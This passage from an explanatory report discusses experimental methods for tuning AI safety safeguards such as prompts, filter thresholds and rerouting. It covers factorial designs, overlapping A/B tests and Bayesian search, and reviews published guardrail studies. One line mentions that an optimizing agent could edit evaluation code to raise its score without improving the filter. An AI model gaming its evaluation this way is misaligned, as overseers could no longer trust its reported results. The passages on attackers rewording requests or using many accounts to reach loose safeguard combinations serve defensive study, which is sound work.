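| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + |

To estimate a main effect, the operator averages the results of the four configurations with a plus in that factor's column and subtracts the average of the four with a minus. The same calculation on a product column gives an interaction, in the halved form that many textbooks use.

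The columns for A × B and C × D are identical, so the operator can calculate only the sum of the two interactions from the eight results, not each one separately. Statisticians call such effects aliases. Here, the prompt's interaction with the input threshold (AB) is an alias of the output threshold's interaction with rerouting (CD). Likewise, AC is an alias of BD, and AD of BC.

Suppose the operator measures the benign refusal rate and gets +1.0 percentage points for AB plus CD. CD is the more likely source, because rerouting shrinks a threshold's effect on refusals, as it does in Fable 5. To check, the operator can run the other eight combinations, in which D has the opposite sign. There the A × B column is the negative of the C × D column, so the same calculation gives AB minus CD. If the result is −0.8, half the sum of the two results gives AB = 0.1 and half their difference gives CD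 = 0.9. Because an interaction is half the difference between two effects, a CD of 0.9 means that raising the output threshold prevents 1.8 points fewer refusals with rerouting on than with it off.

A smaller follow-up can answer the same question, though less precisely. The operator keeps the current prompt and input threshold and tests the four combinations of output threshold and rerouting. Configurations 1 and 5 already cover two of these combinations, but it is safer to run all four together in case traffic has changed.

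Main effects have aliases too, so the effect of A is mixed with the three-way interaction BCD, which measures how much the interaction between two of those settings depends on the third. Experimenters usually ignore such terms on the principle that effects involving fewer factors are more likely to be important. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, a chapter in a statistics textbook, calls this the effect hierarchy principle.

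The principle is only a rule of thumb, and the chapter's data contain an exception. Researchers extracting protein from silk tested all 16 combinations of four settings and measured how much mass the silk lost. Using one bath instead of two lowered the loss by 2.7 percentage points on average, but the three-way interaction among the other settings was larger, at 3.2 points. Suppose the researchers had run only half of the combinations, chosen by D = ABC or its reverse, where D is the number of baths and A, B and C are the other settings. They would have estimated from one half that a single bath lowered the loss by 5.9 points, and from the other that it raised the loss by 0.5.

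A ceiling probably explains this. Several combinations removed 26% or 27% of the mass, apparently close to the most the process could remove, so further improvements could add little. Harmful-answer rates have a similar limit because they cannot fall below zero. If a third independent filter of the same strength is added to filters A and B from the earlier example, the interaction between A and B falls from 64 points to about 13, which is a very large three-way interaction.

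These interactions disappear on a ratio scale. An operator who tests only a fraction of the combinations should therefore analyse the logarithm of the harmful-answer rate, which turns ratios into differences, and convert the results back into counts before making a decision. The operator needs to test each configuration with enough harmful requests to produce some harmful answers, because zero has no logarithm.

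With more settings, an experimenter can choose a fraction that confuses main effects and two-way interactions only with less plausible effects. The same textbook chapter describes a test of six antiviral drugs that used 32 of the 64 combinations. Each drug's main effect was aliased only with a five-way interaction, and each two-way interaction only with a four-way one. An operator with seven safeguard settings needs at least 29 configurations to separate the overall average, 7 main effects and 21 two-way interactions. Much smaller experiments are possible, such as the 12 runs that Gunter uses for six factors, but he warns that using so few runs always risks misleading results.

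### Thresholds between the two levels

Two levels are enough for a setting that is either on or off, but a threshold can take any value, and the best one may lie between the two the operator tested. Testing more values in every combination soon becomes impractical, since three values for each of seven settings make 2,187 configurations.

A response surface is a smooth curve or surface that the operator fits to the results of a smaller number of configurations. For two thresholds x₁ and x₂, the usual equation is

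y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₁x₁² + b₂₂x₂² + b₁₂x₁x₂.

The squared terms allow the result to rise and then fall, and the last term is the interaction. Operators commonly test nine configurations, which are the four corners of a two-by-two experiment, the centre, and four points on the lines that run through the centre. They often start with only the corners and the centre. If the result at the centre differs clearly from the average of the four corners, the surface is curved and the remaining four points are worth testing.

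When the surface has a single peak, the best value of x₁ for a given x₂ is −(b₁ + b₁₂x₂)/(2b₁₁). Unless b₁₂ is zero, the best threshold for one filter depends on the other filter's. Suppose −1 stands for a threshold of 50 and +1 for 80, and the fitted coefficients are b₁ = 2, b₂ = 1, b₁₁ = −4, b₂₂ = −3 and b₁₂ = 4. The peak is at 72.5 for both filters. An operator who starts with both thresholds at 65 and adjusts one at a time would move the first to about 69, the second to 70 and the first again to about 71, approaching the peak slowly. An operator who has the fitted equation can calculate the peak and set both thresholds to 72.5 directly.

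The equation is an approximation and may be badly wrong outside the tested range. The number of coefficients also grows quickly, from 6 for two thresholds to 36 for seven, so operators normally fit the equation only after a smaller experiment has identified the few settings that matter.

### How much data an interaction needs

In a two-by-two test with N observations, each configuration gets N/4, and its average has variance 4σ²/N. The difference between a setting's two effects combines all four averages, so its variance is

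4 × 4σ²/N = 16σ²/N.

The estimate of an interaction has four times the variance of the estimate of a main effect, so detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes four times the data. Detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times the data.

The number of requests needed is a serious obstacle to studying harmful answers. If the harmful-answer rate is near 10% and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, detecting a main effect of two percentage points takes about 7,000 harmful requests in total, and detecting an interaction of one point takes about 113,000. Benign refusals are much easier to study. With a refusal rate near 4%, detecting a main effect of half a point takes about 48,000 legitimate requests and detecting an interaction of a quarter of a point takes about 770,000, but a large service may receive that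 many in a day.

These figures count independent observations. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) warns computing researchers against pseudoreplication, or treating related observations as if they were independent. His example is reporting a million observations after tracking a million data packets in one simulation run, which produces only one independent observation. If an operator assigns configurations by user, N is closer to the number of users than to the number of requests.

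Statisticians have long disagreed about how much it matters that interactions are hard to detect. Neyman called them "practically undetectable" in experiments of the size common in 1935. Yates replied that only factorial experiments can assess interactions at all, and that researchers establish them over a series of experiments. This reply is less reassuring for an AI company, which may replace its model before it completes the series.

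Walwyn and colleagues object to the claim, common in medicine, that detecting an interaction takes four times as many patients as detecting a main effect. Yates defined the interaction as half the difference between one setting's effects at the two levels of another, which gives it the same variance as a main effect. But halving the difference also halves its error, so the interaction is no easier to detect. How easy it is to detect depends on its size. If the setting has no effect at one of those levels, like x₂ in the BMW example, the difference is twice the main effect, and the interaction and main effect are equally easy to detect.

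Interactions that could trap an operator who changes one safeguard at a time are even easier to detect. In the earlier example, a less cautious prompt and a stricter filter helped only together. The interaction was 20 points, while the main effects were only 6 for the prompt and 4 for the filter. In any two-by-two trap of this kind, the interaction is more than twice as large as either main effect, so an experiment big enough to measure the main effects will usually find it. Interactions that need sixteen times the data are mostly too small to reverse a decision, although they may still affect how many harmful answers the operator should expect.

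Walwyn and colleagues cite work from 2013 showing that testing for an interaction first, and dropping it from the analysis if it is not statistically significant, biases the estimated effects even when there is no interaction. They also describe a newer approach for combining the parts of a medical programme. Researchers estimate the expected outcome of every combination, weighting different outcomes by importance, and choose the best combination. An operator could do the same with harmful answers and refusals of benign requests, and would have to state how many such refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer.

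### Leaving out dangerous combinations

A full factorial experiment includes the configuration in which every safeguard is at its most permissive, and an operator may reasonably refuse to expose the public to it. Test-track engineers have similar problems. Werling and colleagues advise checking every planned run for combinations that are impossible, such as rain in a tunnel, or dangerous to the staff. Software can then choose the set of remaining combinations that keeps the estimates as precise as possible, a method called D-optimal design.

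If an experiment skips a combination, no software can recover the result it would have given. In the earlier example, the harmful-answer rate was 20% with either filter on and 4% with both on. If the operator never runs the system with both off, the three results can't measure the interaction, and the operator can only guess the fourth by assuming how the filters' effects combine. If the effects add up in percentage points, the missing rate is 20 + 20 − 4 = 36%. If they multiply, it is 20 × 20 / 4 = 100%, which is the true figure in this example. The three results fit both assumptions equally well.

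With three settings, leaving out one of the eight combinations does less damage. The operator can still estimate every main effect and two-way interaction by assuming there is no three-way interaction, but each estimate draws on only four of the seven remaining combinations. If those seven share the traffic equally, the variance of a main effect rises from 4σ²/N to 7σ²/N.

A fractional experiment gives the operator some choice about which combinations to run. In the table of eight configurations above, number 8 loosens all four safeguards. The other half of the 16 combinations excludes that configuration but includes four that loosen three safeguards. Which half is safer depends on whether the one safeguard not loosened can stop most of what the other three let through.

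The operator can also test smaller changes, such as raising each threshold by 5 points instead of 10. If effects are roughly proportional to the size of the change, halving every change halves the main effects and quarters the two-way interactions. The operator then needs four times as much data to detect the main effects and sixteen times as much to detect the interactions. The longer experiment exposes more users to whatever risk remains. Replaying stored harmful requests through the most permissive configuration exposes no users, but it would miss any new attacks that people may try once the safeguards are looser.

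## The case for running separate tests at the same time

A factorial experiment needs someone to plan it. On a large online service, many teams may be changing the product in the same week, and few companies try to fit all their changes into one design. Instead, each team runs its own A/B test. The company assigns users to each test by a separate random draw, so one person can be in many tests at once. *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (Lopez Kaufman, Pitchforth and Vermeer, 2017) reports that staff at the travel company ran more than a thousand experiments at a time and tested even bug fixes this way.

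An AI company could do the same. One team would test a new safety prompt, another a filter threshold and a third a rerouting rule, all on the same users. Each team would analyze its own result without accounting for the other tests.

Companies began overlapping tests because they were running out of users. If each user can be in only one test, a business as large as Microsoft's Bing has room for about a hundred tests at once, according to *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery* (Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley). *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal, O'Brien and Meyer, 2010), a paper from Google, describes a system that makes room for more by sorting tests into layers, such as one for advertising and one for search. Tests that might conflict go in the same layer, and each user can be in only one test per layer. The system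 assigns users independently in each layer, so tests in different layers can overlap.

### A factorial experiment that nobody planned

*How To Run Many Tests At Once* (Vermeer, 2023) uses a small example to show why teams can ignore each other's tests. One change raises a metric by 5%, another raises it by 10%, and the effects add up.

| | Test 1: current version | Test 1: new version |
|---|---|---|
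| **Test 2: current version** | 0 | +5% |
| **Test 2: new version** | +10% | +15% |

The first team's control group contains equal numbers of users from both versions of test 2, so it averages +5%. The group with the new version averages +10%. The 5% difference is correct because test 2 shifted both groups equally.

Assigning users to each test independently produces a very large factorial experiment. Twenty tests with two versions each make over a million configurations. Most configurations may have hardly any users, but each team still estimates its main effect from everyone in its test. Teams usually don't examine the interactions.

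If two changes do interact, each team's result is an average over users who have the other team's change and users who don't, and that mix ends with the tests. Vermeer gives a hypothetical example on lukasvermeer.nl in which one team turns a button's text pink while another turns its background pink. Either change alone raises sign-ups by 10%, but together they make the text unreadable. Each team measures a 45% drop and abandons a change that would have helped on its own.

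The averages do offer some protection against the opposite mistake. When two tests cover the same users and split them equally, the two main effects add up exactly to the difference between launching both changes and launching neither. Random error aside, if both averages are positive, launching both changes raises the overall score, although one of the changes alone might raise it more. In the earlier example with a less cautious prompt and a stricter filter, the main effects were 6 and 4 points, and the two changes together raised the score by 10, from 70 to 80. Two teams that each launched after a positive result would reach 80, while one-at-a-time tuning stayed at 70.

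When the tests only partly overlap, however, the overall score can improve while users who get both changes are harmed. Hosseini (2026) simulates this in *Multi-Experiment Analysis* with two tests that each reach 30% of users, with 9% in both. The first change adds 3 points to a metric and the second adds 4, but together they subtract 3. Most users in each test don't get the other change, so the teams measure average gains of 1.5 and 2.5 points. Both changes launch, and the metric rises across all users, but the 9% who get both are worse off than before.

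### What isolation costs

The obvious precaution is to give each test its own users. If N users are split equally among k tests, the variance of each estimated effect rises from 4σ²/N to 4kσ²/N. Seven isolated tests therefore need seven times as much data as seven overlapping ones for the same precision. Running them one after another on all the traffic takes just as long in total, although the first results arrive sooner. Testing all seven changes in one experiment with a shared control group reduces the variance to 16σ²/N, the same as for a plan of single changes.

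Testing changes on separate groups of users also delays the discovery of conflicts between them. *Avoiding interaction effects in online experimentation* (lukasvermeer.nl, 2023) points out that no user gets both changes until both have launched. Every user then gets the combination, whereas two overlapping tests with equal splits would have shown it to a quarter of them. Vermeer recommends separating only changes that would break the product together, and checking the rest for interactions. Vermeer thinks worrying about interactions does more harm than the interactions themselves, because it slows teams down and undermines trust in their results.

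### Microsoft's search for interactions

Vermeer cites Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* as evidence that interactions are rare. In it, Monwhea Jeng of the company's experimentation team reports a search for interactions in a major product group. The group assigned users to every test independently and isolated none of the tests.

The researchers picked one day for each of four products, all of which ran hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. They paired every test running on a product that day with every other. For each pair and each of the product's metrics, they calculated one test's effect twice, once among users with the other test's current version and once among users with its new version. They then used a chi-square test to check whether the two effects differed by more than chance would explain.

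This produced hundreds of thousands of p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no interaction. Without any interactions, 5% of the p-values should fall below 0.05 and 0.1% below 0.001. The results for all four products were very close to this pattern.

To find p-values too small to attribute to chance, the researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks all m p-values and compares the smallest with a threshold of q/m, the second smallest with 2q/m, and so on, where q is the tolerated share of false alarms among flagged results. It then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold and flags that one and all smaller ones.

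Three products had no flagged results. The fourth had them in about one in 50,000 cases, where a case is one pair of tests compared on one metric. The researchers checked the flagged cases by hand and found none in which both effects were statistically significant and in opposite directions. Either the effects had the same direction but different sizes, or one was not statistically significant.

Jeng acknowledges that the study could have missed small interactions, such as an effect of 10% in one group and 11% in the other. Such differences rarely matter at Microsoft, where teams run most tests only to decide whether to launch a feature.

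But the study could have missed some larger interactions. If there were 200,000 comparisons and q was 5%, a lone interaction would need a p-value below 0.00000025, which means an estimate more than five times its standard error. An interaction's standard error is also twice that of a main effect. The study would therefore reliably find a lone interaction only if it was about four times as large as the smallest main effect that a single test on the same data could reliably find. A somewhat smaller interaction could still reverse a decision. The study is much stronger evidence that such interactions are uncommon than that none exist, because thousands of them would have produced a visible surplus of small p-values.

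### Checks at Booking.com and Vista

Booking.com tried to keep its tests independent by preventing the product's code from finding out which other experiments a visitor was in. Programmers therefore could not make one feature behave differently depending on another team's test. Lopez Kaufman and colleagues explain that results would otherwise depend on whatever else was running and would predict the effect of a launch poorly. This rule can't stop two changes from clashing on the visitor's screen, and their paper describes no check for such interactions. It does describe monitoring that could trace serious harm to an experiment within a minute, and a policy that let anyone in the company stop a harmful experiment.

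Vermeer later worked at Vista, an online printing company that did build such checks, and explains them on lukasvermeer.nl. The first is a chi-square test on the number of users in each combination of versions, which shows whether one test affects who enters another. The second fits the equation

y = a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂,

where y is the metric and x₁ and x₂ are 0 for the current version and 1 for the new one. The coefficient d is the interaction. Vista had found no interactions when Vermeer wrote, but its teams chose which pairs to check, so this was not a systematic survey like Microsoft's.

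### Evidence that interactions matter

Abbasi and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion after studying 27 important tests at a large e-commerce company, using data from nearly 1.8 billion visits. They checked each test for interactions with the 50 other tests whose new versions most often appeared in the same visits. On average, 21.4% of these, or about 11 of the 50, interacted significantly with the main test at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce two or three. In 68% of the tests, the usual estimate was positive, but the estimate adjusted for interactions was negative or indistinguishable from zero.

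These figures probably overstate the problem. With so many visits, even tiny interactions can be statistically significant. The researchers also grouped visits by the changes shoppers had encountered, not by the versions assigned to them. Shoppers who reach the checkout encounter more tests and are more likely to buy, so if the main test affects how far shoppers get, this grouping compares different kinds of shoppers. In the researchers' simulations, the usual estimate was biased only when assignments to different tests were correlated, which independent assignment is meant to prevent. The researchers accept that interactions may have little effect on companies' decisions and worry mainly about academics who publish the estimates as scientific findings.

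LinkedIn found a large interaction between two tests on a page that led to paid subscriptions. One test compared five versions of a message on the page, and the other compared page layouts. When the layout test was analysed separately, the best new layout raised the conversion rate by 26.2%. With the current message, the gain was 48.6%. The lower figure was an average across all five messages, so it was not the gain for any single page that LinkedIn could launch. The new layout did better in both analyses, so the interaction did not change the choice of layout.

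Hosseini, who developed the method behind this analysis, agrees that most interactions are small. The method groups users by which tests they entered, compares versions within each group and weights the results by group size. It can therefore use tests that separate teams have already run to recover most of what a factorial experiment would show. In an audit of about 50 such analyses, 80–85% changed or informed a decision, though staff had presumably picked cases where they expected the result to matter.

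### Safeguards act on the same request

Microsoft's figure of one in 50,000 covers every pair of tests, related or not. A product with 300 tests has 44,850 pairs, and most of them probably change unrelated things, such as the order of search results and the look of a menu. The rate among pairs that change the same thing could be far higher. Tests of safeguards are in this group because the prompt, the filters and the rerouting rule can all affect what happens to a single request, and a later safeguard can act only on what the earlier ones let through.

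A stricter input filter changes the mix of requests that reach the output filter. LinkedIn had a similar problem with two notification tests. Only 4% of the first test's control group went on to enter the second test, compared with 21% of members who got the new version, so the groups in the second test were no longer typical of LinkedIn's members. An operator can avoid this distortion by assigning versions before the first safeguard acts and counting every request from that point, including those that never reach the output filter.

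The usual rule for conflicting tests would put nearly all safeguard tests in one layer and remove the benefit of overlapping. It makes more sense to let the tests overlap and examine their interactions. Seven safeguard tests form only 21 pairs, so on a single metric an interaction would stand out at about three standard errors, instead of the five or more that Microsoft's study required.

Overlapping tests also create combinations that nobody has chosen. If four teams each test a looser safeguard on half the users, one user in 16 gets all four. An attacker with 16 accounts would have a 64% chance of getting all four on at least one account. The operator can block the combination, but this makes assignments to the four tests correlated and biases simple comparisons between versions, so the teams would have to analyse their tests together.

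Even a thorough check for interactions can miss one that affects only harmful requests. Take filters A and B from the earlier examples, which independently block 80% of harmful requests and 3% of legitimate ones each. Suppose two teams test switching them off, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The interaction among legitimate requests contributes 0.09 percentage points to the overall share of requests blocked. The interaction among harmful requests is 64 points, but because harmful requests are so rare, it contributes only 0.0064 points, about as much as the random error that remains after 100 million requests.

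Each team would see refusals fall by about 3 points and might well launch its change. With both filters off, the harmful-answer rate would rise from 4% to 100%. The same 100 million requests include about 10,000 harmful ones. If the operator could identify these and analyse them separately, it would estimate an interaction of 64 points, with a standard error of about 1.2.

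## The case for automatic search over all the settings

Two teams can each make a reasonable decision and still leave both filters off, because neither is responsible for the configuration as a whole. The fourth view is that an algorithm should choose the whole configuration. The operator lists the settings and their allowed values and defines a good result, and the algorithm chooses which configurations to try. It doesn't have to estimate any single setting's effect correctly as long as it finds a good configuration.

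According to *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025), Meta, Google, LinkedIn and other internet companies already tune ranking systems by automatic search, and the usual alternative is for an expert to adjust settings by hand. *Harbor* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) argues that automatic search also beats adding features by hand in the software around AI agents, once there are more than a handful of on-off switches. *MoMHa* (2026) offers some evidence for tuning everything together. A search that pursued accuracy, safety and low token use at once scored 2.7 points higher overall than one that pursued accuracy first and token use second.

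### One round of the search

The most common method is Bayesian optimization. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that Facebook used for live tests. It starts by testing a batch of configurations spread across the allowed range. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested configuration a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ. The model assumes that similar configurations get similar scores, so σ grows with distance from the configurations already tested.

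Next, the algorithm ranks the untested configurations by a formula such as expected improvement. If y* is the best score so far and higher is better, the expected improvement is

σ × [zΦ(z) + φ(z)], where z = (μ − y*)/σ,

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score so far is 70. Candidate P has a predicted score of 71 with a standard deviation of 1, and candidate Q has a predicted score of 68 with a standard deviation of 6. The expected improvement is 1.1 for P and 1.5 for Q, so the algorithm tries Q, whose score will probably be lower but could be much higher. It then adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats the process.

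Because the algorithm can change several settings at once, it can find combinations that help only together, such as a less cautious prompt and a stricter filter. It also accounts for lucky results. An adaptive one-at-a-time plan treats the best measured score as the true one, whereas Letham and colleagues average the expected improvement over many sets of possible true scores that fit the noisy data.

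Testing on live traffic leaves little time to repeat the loop. Feng and colleagues report that tests often take weeks, which limits teams to two to four rounds, usually with 8 to 64 configurations in each. In Facebook's test of a ranking system with six settings, the first batch had 31 configurations and the algorithm chose only three more. One of those three beat every earlier configuration while meeting a limit on a second metric. The first batch was already about large enough to fit a quadratic response surface, which has 28 coefficients for six settings, so most of the work in such a search is an ordinary designed experiment.

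The method suits thresholds better than prompts. A small change in a threshold usually makes a small difference to an average over many users, which fits the model's assumption, but changing a few words in a prompt can make a large difference. Letham and colleagues also say that their formula is not useful for discrete settings, because it always gives a value of zero for testing the same configuration again.

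Search can also create extra work for reviewers, because ordinary Bayesian optimization often changes settings that hardly matter, and somebody has to check each change for side effects. *BONSAI* (Daulton, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by resetting the proposed changes to their default values one at a time, for as long as the proposal loses little of its expected value. The result is easier to review and undo, which was much of the appeal of changing one setting at a time. Because *BONSAI* also handles settings one at a time, it can miss a simpler configuration that requires resetting two together. This made little difference in small problems where Daulton and colleagues could check every subset of the changes.

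### A limit on harm or a price for it

An algorithm needs a precise definition of a good result, and the simplest is a weighted sum of the two error rates. These three configurations are invented:

| Configuration | Harmful-answer rate | Benign refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% |
| B | 6% | 6.5% |
| C | 10% | 1% |

If both rates count equally and lower totals are better, C is best with 11 points, against 12 for A and 12.5 for B. C answers five times as many harmful requests as A, but its refusal rate is nine points lower, which outweighs the increase in harmful answers under this scoring. An operator who instead limits harmful answers to 6% and asks for the fewest refusals within that limit gets B.

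A weighted search can never choose B, whatever the weights, even though B may be the compromise the operator wants. B beats A only if one point of harmful answers counts as less than 0.875 points of refusals, and it beats C only if one point counts as more than 1.375. No weight satisfies both conditions. A limit has its own drawback, because reductions below the limit don't count in a setting's favor. An operator who values further reductions can combine a limit with a weighted score.

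Which error the search limits also matters. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes an AI agent that rewrites filter prompts to raise the average of the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed, while keeping false positives to at most 1%. The cap protects legitimate users, but there is no similar limit on missed attacks.

Bayesian optimization can include a limit by multiplying each candidate's expected improvement by the probability that it meets the limit. If P has a 95% chance of keeping harmful answers below the ceiling and Q only 40%, their values become 1.0 and 0.6, and the algorithm now tries P. The algorithm may still try a configuration that breaks the limit. When Facebook tuned seven settings of its server software, it wanted to cut processing time without using more memory. The median probability of meeting the memory limit was 0.77 in the first 30 trials and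 0.89 in the 70 that the algorithm chose. Those trials replayed user traffic on separate machines, so a breach did little harm, whereas on a live AI service real people would receive harmful answers.

### Searching without unsafe trials

Some algorithms are designed to avoid such breaches altogether. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the controls of a flying quadrotor with a method that tests only configurations it predicts to be safe with high probability. The operator supplies at least one configuration known to be safe. The algorithm uses the results so far to calculate a pessimistic estimate of safety for every other configuration, and tests only those whose estimate meets the limit. Each result can make more configurations eligible.

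A safe search can pass through configurations that are worse but not dangerous. In the prompt and filter example, it could try the stricter filter first, even though that lowers the score from 70 to 64, and then switch to the less cautious prompt with that filter in place. It cannot pass through unsafe configurations, so it finds only the best configuration it can reach from the starting point through safe ones. The search would also need evidence that the new prompt is safe before trying it, and similar wording to the old prompt is weak evidence.

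The safety guarantee holds only if the pessimistic estimates are pessimistic enough. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation replaced the theoretically valid margin with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, and so lost the guarantee. The valid margin requires an upper bound on a mathematical measure of how irregular the unknown function is, and engineers currently have no reliable way to obtain that bound. In simulations, a bound that was too low led to unsafe trials. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer study behind this critique, adds that a very high bound can leave the search stuck at its starting point.

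Fiedler and colleagues propose using two quantities that engineers can sometimes know: the most the safety measure can change for a given change in a setting, and the largest possible measurement error. Suppose an operator measures a harmful-answer rate of 3%, with an error of at most 0.5 points, and wants to stay below 5%. If raising the threshold by one point can add at most 0.2 points of harmful answers, the operator can safely raise it by up to 7.5 points.

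Physics or a good simulation may give the slope for a robot, but the slope for a filter depends on how many harmful requests score just above the current threshold, and attackers can change that number by rewording their requests. Sampling error has no firm maximum either. The method could still make live tests more cautious, but its guarantee would depend on assumptions that an AI company can hardly verify.

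### A search over 48 configurations

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested safeguards around Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using stored prompts rather than live users. Four short prompt snippets, two against jailbreaks and two against malware, could each be on or off. A classifier scored each exchange for harmfulness and ran in one of three modes, giving 16 × 3 = 48 configurations.

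A full grid search tested every configuration on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak attempts and 50 benign prompts. Optuna, a standard search program, then ran 24 trials with 10 prompts of each kind and retested its best five configurations on the full sets. Its score weighted each attack success rate at 0.4, and flagged benign answers and delay at 0.1 each. The best configuration Optuna found matched or slightly improved on the best from the grid search, and finding it took about an eighth of the time. Because the grid search covered every configuration, any improvement must have come from random variation between runs.

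Most of the saving came from using fewer prompts. The grid took 7,200 answers and the 24 trials took 720, but a grid with 10 prompts of each kind would have needed only 1,440. Choosing which configurations to test therefore saved at most half of those 1,440 answers, before counting the 750 in the retest. The search was also easy, because a random draw of 24 of the 48 configurations would include at least one of the best five more than 97% of the time. Abdulkadir did not compare Optuna with random choice.

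The scoring has a deeper problem, because the same classifier served as both filter and judge. Any kind of harm it missed was neither blocked nor counted, as Abdulkadir acknowledges. The mode names are also misleading. "Mild" blocks exchanges that score 0.5 or more, while "strict" blocks only those that score 0.8 or more, so "mild" is actually stricter. Someone who read that the search favored mild filtering could easily loosen a real filter by mistake.

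The mild filter's results suggest that the judge was unreliable. With that filter on, Abdulkadir's table still lists 88% or 90% of jailbreak attempts as successful. If the judge also used the usual cut-off of 0.5, every answer that passed the filter would have counted as safe. The remaining "successes" would then be the filter's canned refusals, perhaps misjudged because the classifier also reads the user's prompt.

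The score also did not penalize refusing legitimate requests. The benign measure counted answers that the classifier flagged as harmful, so replacing them with refusals should lower it. With a reliable judge, a system that refused everything would have scored almost perfectly. Abdulkadir suggests that a real deployment should treat attacks and helpfulness as separate objectives or set limits on them. A search optimizes the score it is given, so a mistake in the score does more damage than it would if a person were comparing a few configurations by eye.

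### Three thresholds tuned together

A later study, *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026), measured refusals directly and checked its results on new prompts. It used 720 prompts labeled harmful and 250 benign ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo. The filter was Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question the developer sets. In the tiered version, the system blocks a prompt that scores at or above an upper threshold and passes one that scores below a lower threshold. For prompts in between, the LLM writes an answer, and the system blocks that answer if its score reaches a third threshold.

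Cognetti and Krishnamachari stored one answer per prompt and all the scores they might need, so a computer could work out the results for any setting of the three thresholds without running the models again. It searched the combinations in steps of 0.01 for the highest average of accuracy on harmful prompts and accuracy on benign prompts.

| Policy | Thresholds | Harmful prompts answered | Benign prompts refused |
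|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered, original | 0.30 / 0.90 / 0.50 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Tiered, tuned jointly | 0.60 / 0.78 / 0.43 | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Single input filter, retuned | 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |

Joint tuning cut the number of harmful prompts answered from 40 to 27 without refusing any more benign ones. It also cut the number of answers needing a second check from 79 to 28. But retuning the input filter's threshold alone reduced the number of harmful prompts answered to about 33, which is more than half of the reduction from joint tuning.

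Even that small advantage disappeared on new prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the data, allowing refusals of at most 10% of benign prompts, and tested them on the other 40%. The tiered system and the single filter both answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of benign ones. The search had set both of the tiered system's input thresholds to 0.45, so no prompts fell between them for review. The tiered system was in effect a single filter, almost the same as the one it was compared with, which had a threshold of 0.44.

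The excess refusals are weak evidence of overfitting. The test set had only 100 benign prompts, and chance could easily produce 14 refusals where the limit would allow 10. Some overshoot is still likely in any search of this kind. Allowing more refusals makes it possible to reduce harmful answers, so the search tends to end right at the limit. Among configurations near the limit, it favors those that happened to refuse few of the tuning prompts. An operator who needs to refuse at most 10% of benign prompts in new traffic should therefore tune to a lower limit.

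### Checking the winner on fresh data

The more configurations a search compares, the more its best result is likely to owe to luck. Suppose 48 configurations all have a true attack success rate of about 45%, and each is tested on its own 50 prompts. Sampling error is 7 percentage points per configuration, so the best one would appear about 16 points better than it is. Testing every configuration on the same prompts, as Abdulkadir did, reduces this error because an unusually easy or hard set of prompts affects them all similarly. But it doesn't show whether the best configuration will do well on other prompts.

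MAS-Guard guards against this by keeping its development data separate from its test data. It also prevents the AI agent from changing the evaluation code, because the agent could otherwise raise its score without improving the filter.

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) also attaches a statistical guarantee to the prompt it selects. The filter is a general-purpose language model whose prompt tells it what to block. The operator sets a maximum missed-attack rate α, and the method looks for the prompt that passes the most benign requests within that limit. It uses one set of data to write prompts, a second to certify them and a third for the final test.

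The simpler of their two procedures, CPS, writes 20 prompts before touching the certification data. For each prompt it counts the missed attacks and calculates the highest true rate still compatible with that count. It discards prompts for which this upper bound exceeds α and picks the most permissive of the rest. To allow for choosing among N prompts, it divides the permitted chance of error δ by N. A prompt that misses none of m attacks therefore qualifies if

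(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ/N.

With α = 1% and δ = 10%, a single prompt would need 230 attacks without a miss, and each of 20 prompts would need 528. Lowering the limit α to 0.1% would raise the number for each of the 20 prompts to about 5,300.

CPS fails if none of its 20 prompts is good enough, which happened in 4 of 12 prompt-injection tests. The second procedure, CRISP, keeps rewriting prompts based on the results. It alternates between making a certified prompt more permissive and making an uncertified one catch more attacks. To keep the search from overfitting the certification data, CRISP reveals only whether a bound calculated on the training data held up and, if it didn't, a rounded estimate. CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all 12 tests.

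Every certified prompt kept its missed-attack rate within its limit on the final test data. In one test, raising the limit from 10% to 20% and then 30% increased the share of benign requests passed from 78% to 85% and then 89%. An alternative optimizer that targeted average accuracy passed 95% but missed 40% of attacks. The certificates are also conservative, so users face more blocking than the limits require. Over 50 random splits of one dataset, the missed-attack rate averaged 9% under a 20% limit and 15% under a 30% limit.

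The certificate covers new cases drawn from the same population as the certification data. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the attacks, the users or the judging model can invalidate it, so [drift after tuning](#) remains a danger. The certificate does not limit refusals of benign requests or cover attackers who adapt. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A separate test, which the guarantee does not cover, gave encouraging results with up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. The strictest CRISP prompt let through no more than 7% of the attacks, while a prompt tuned for average accuracy let through 80%.

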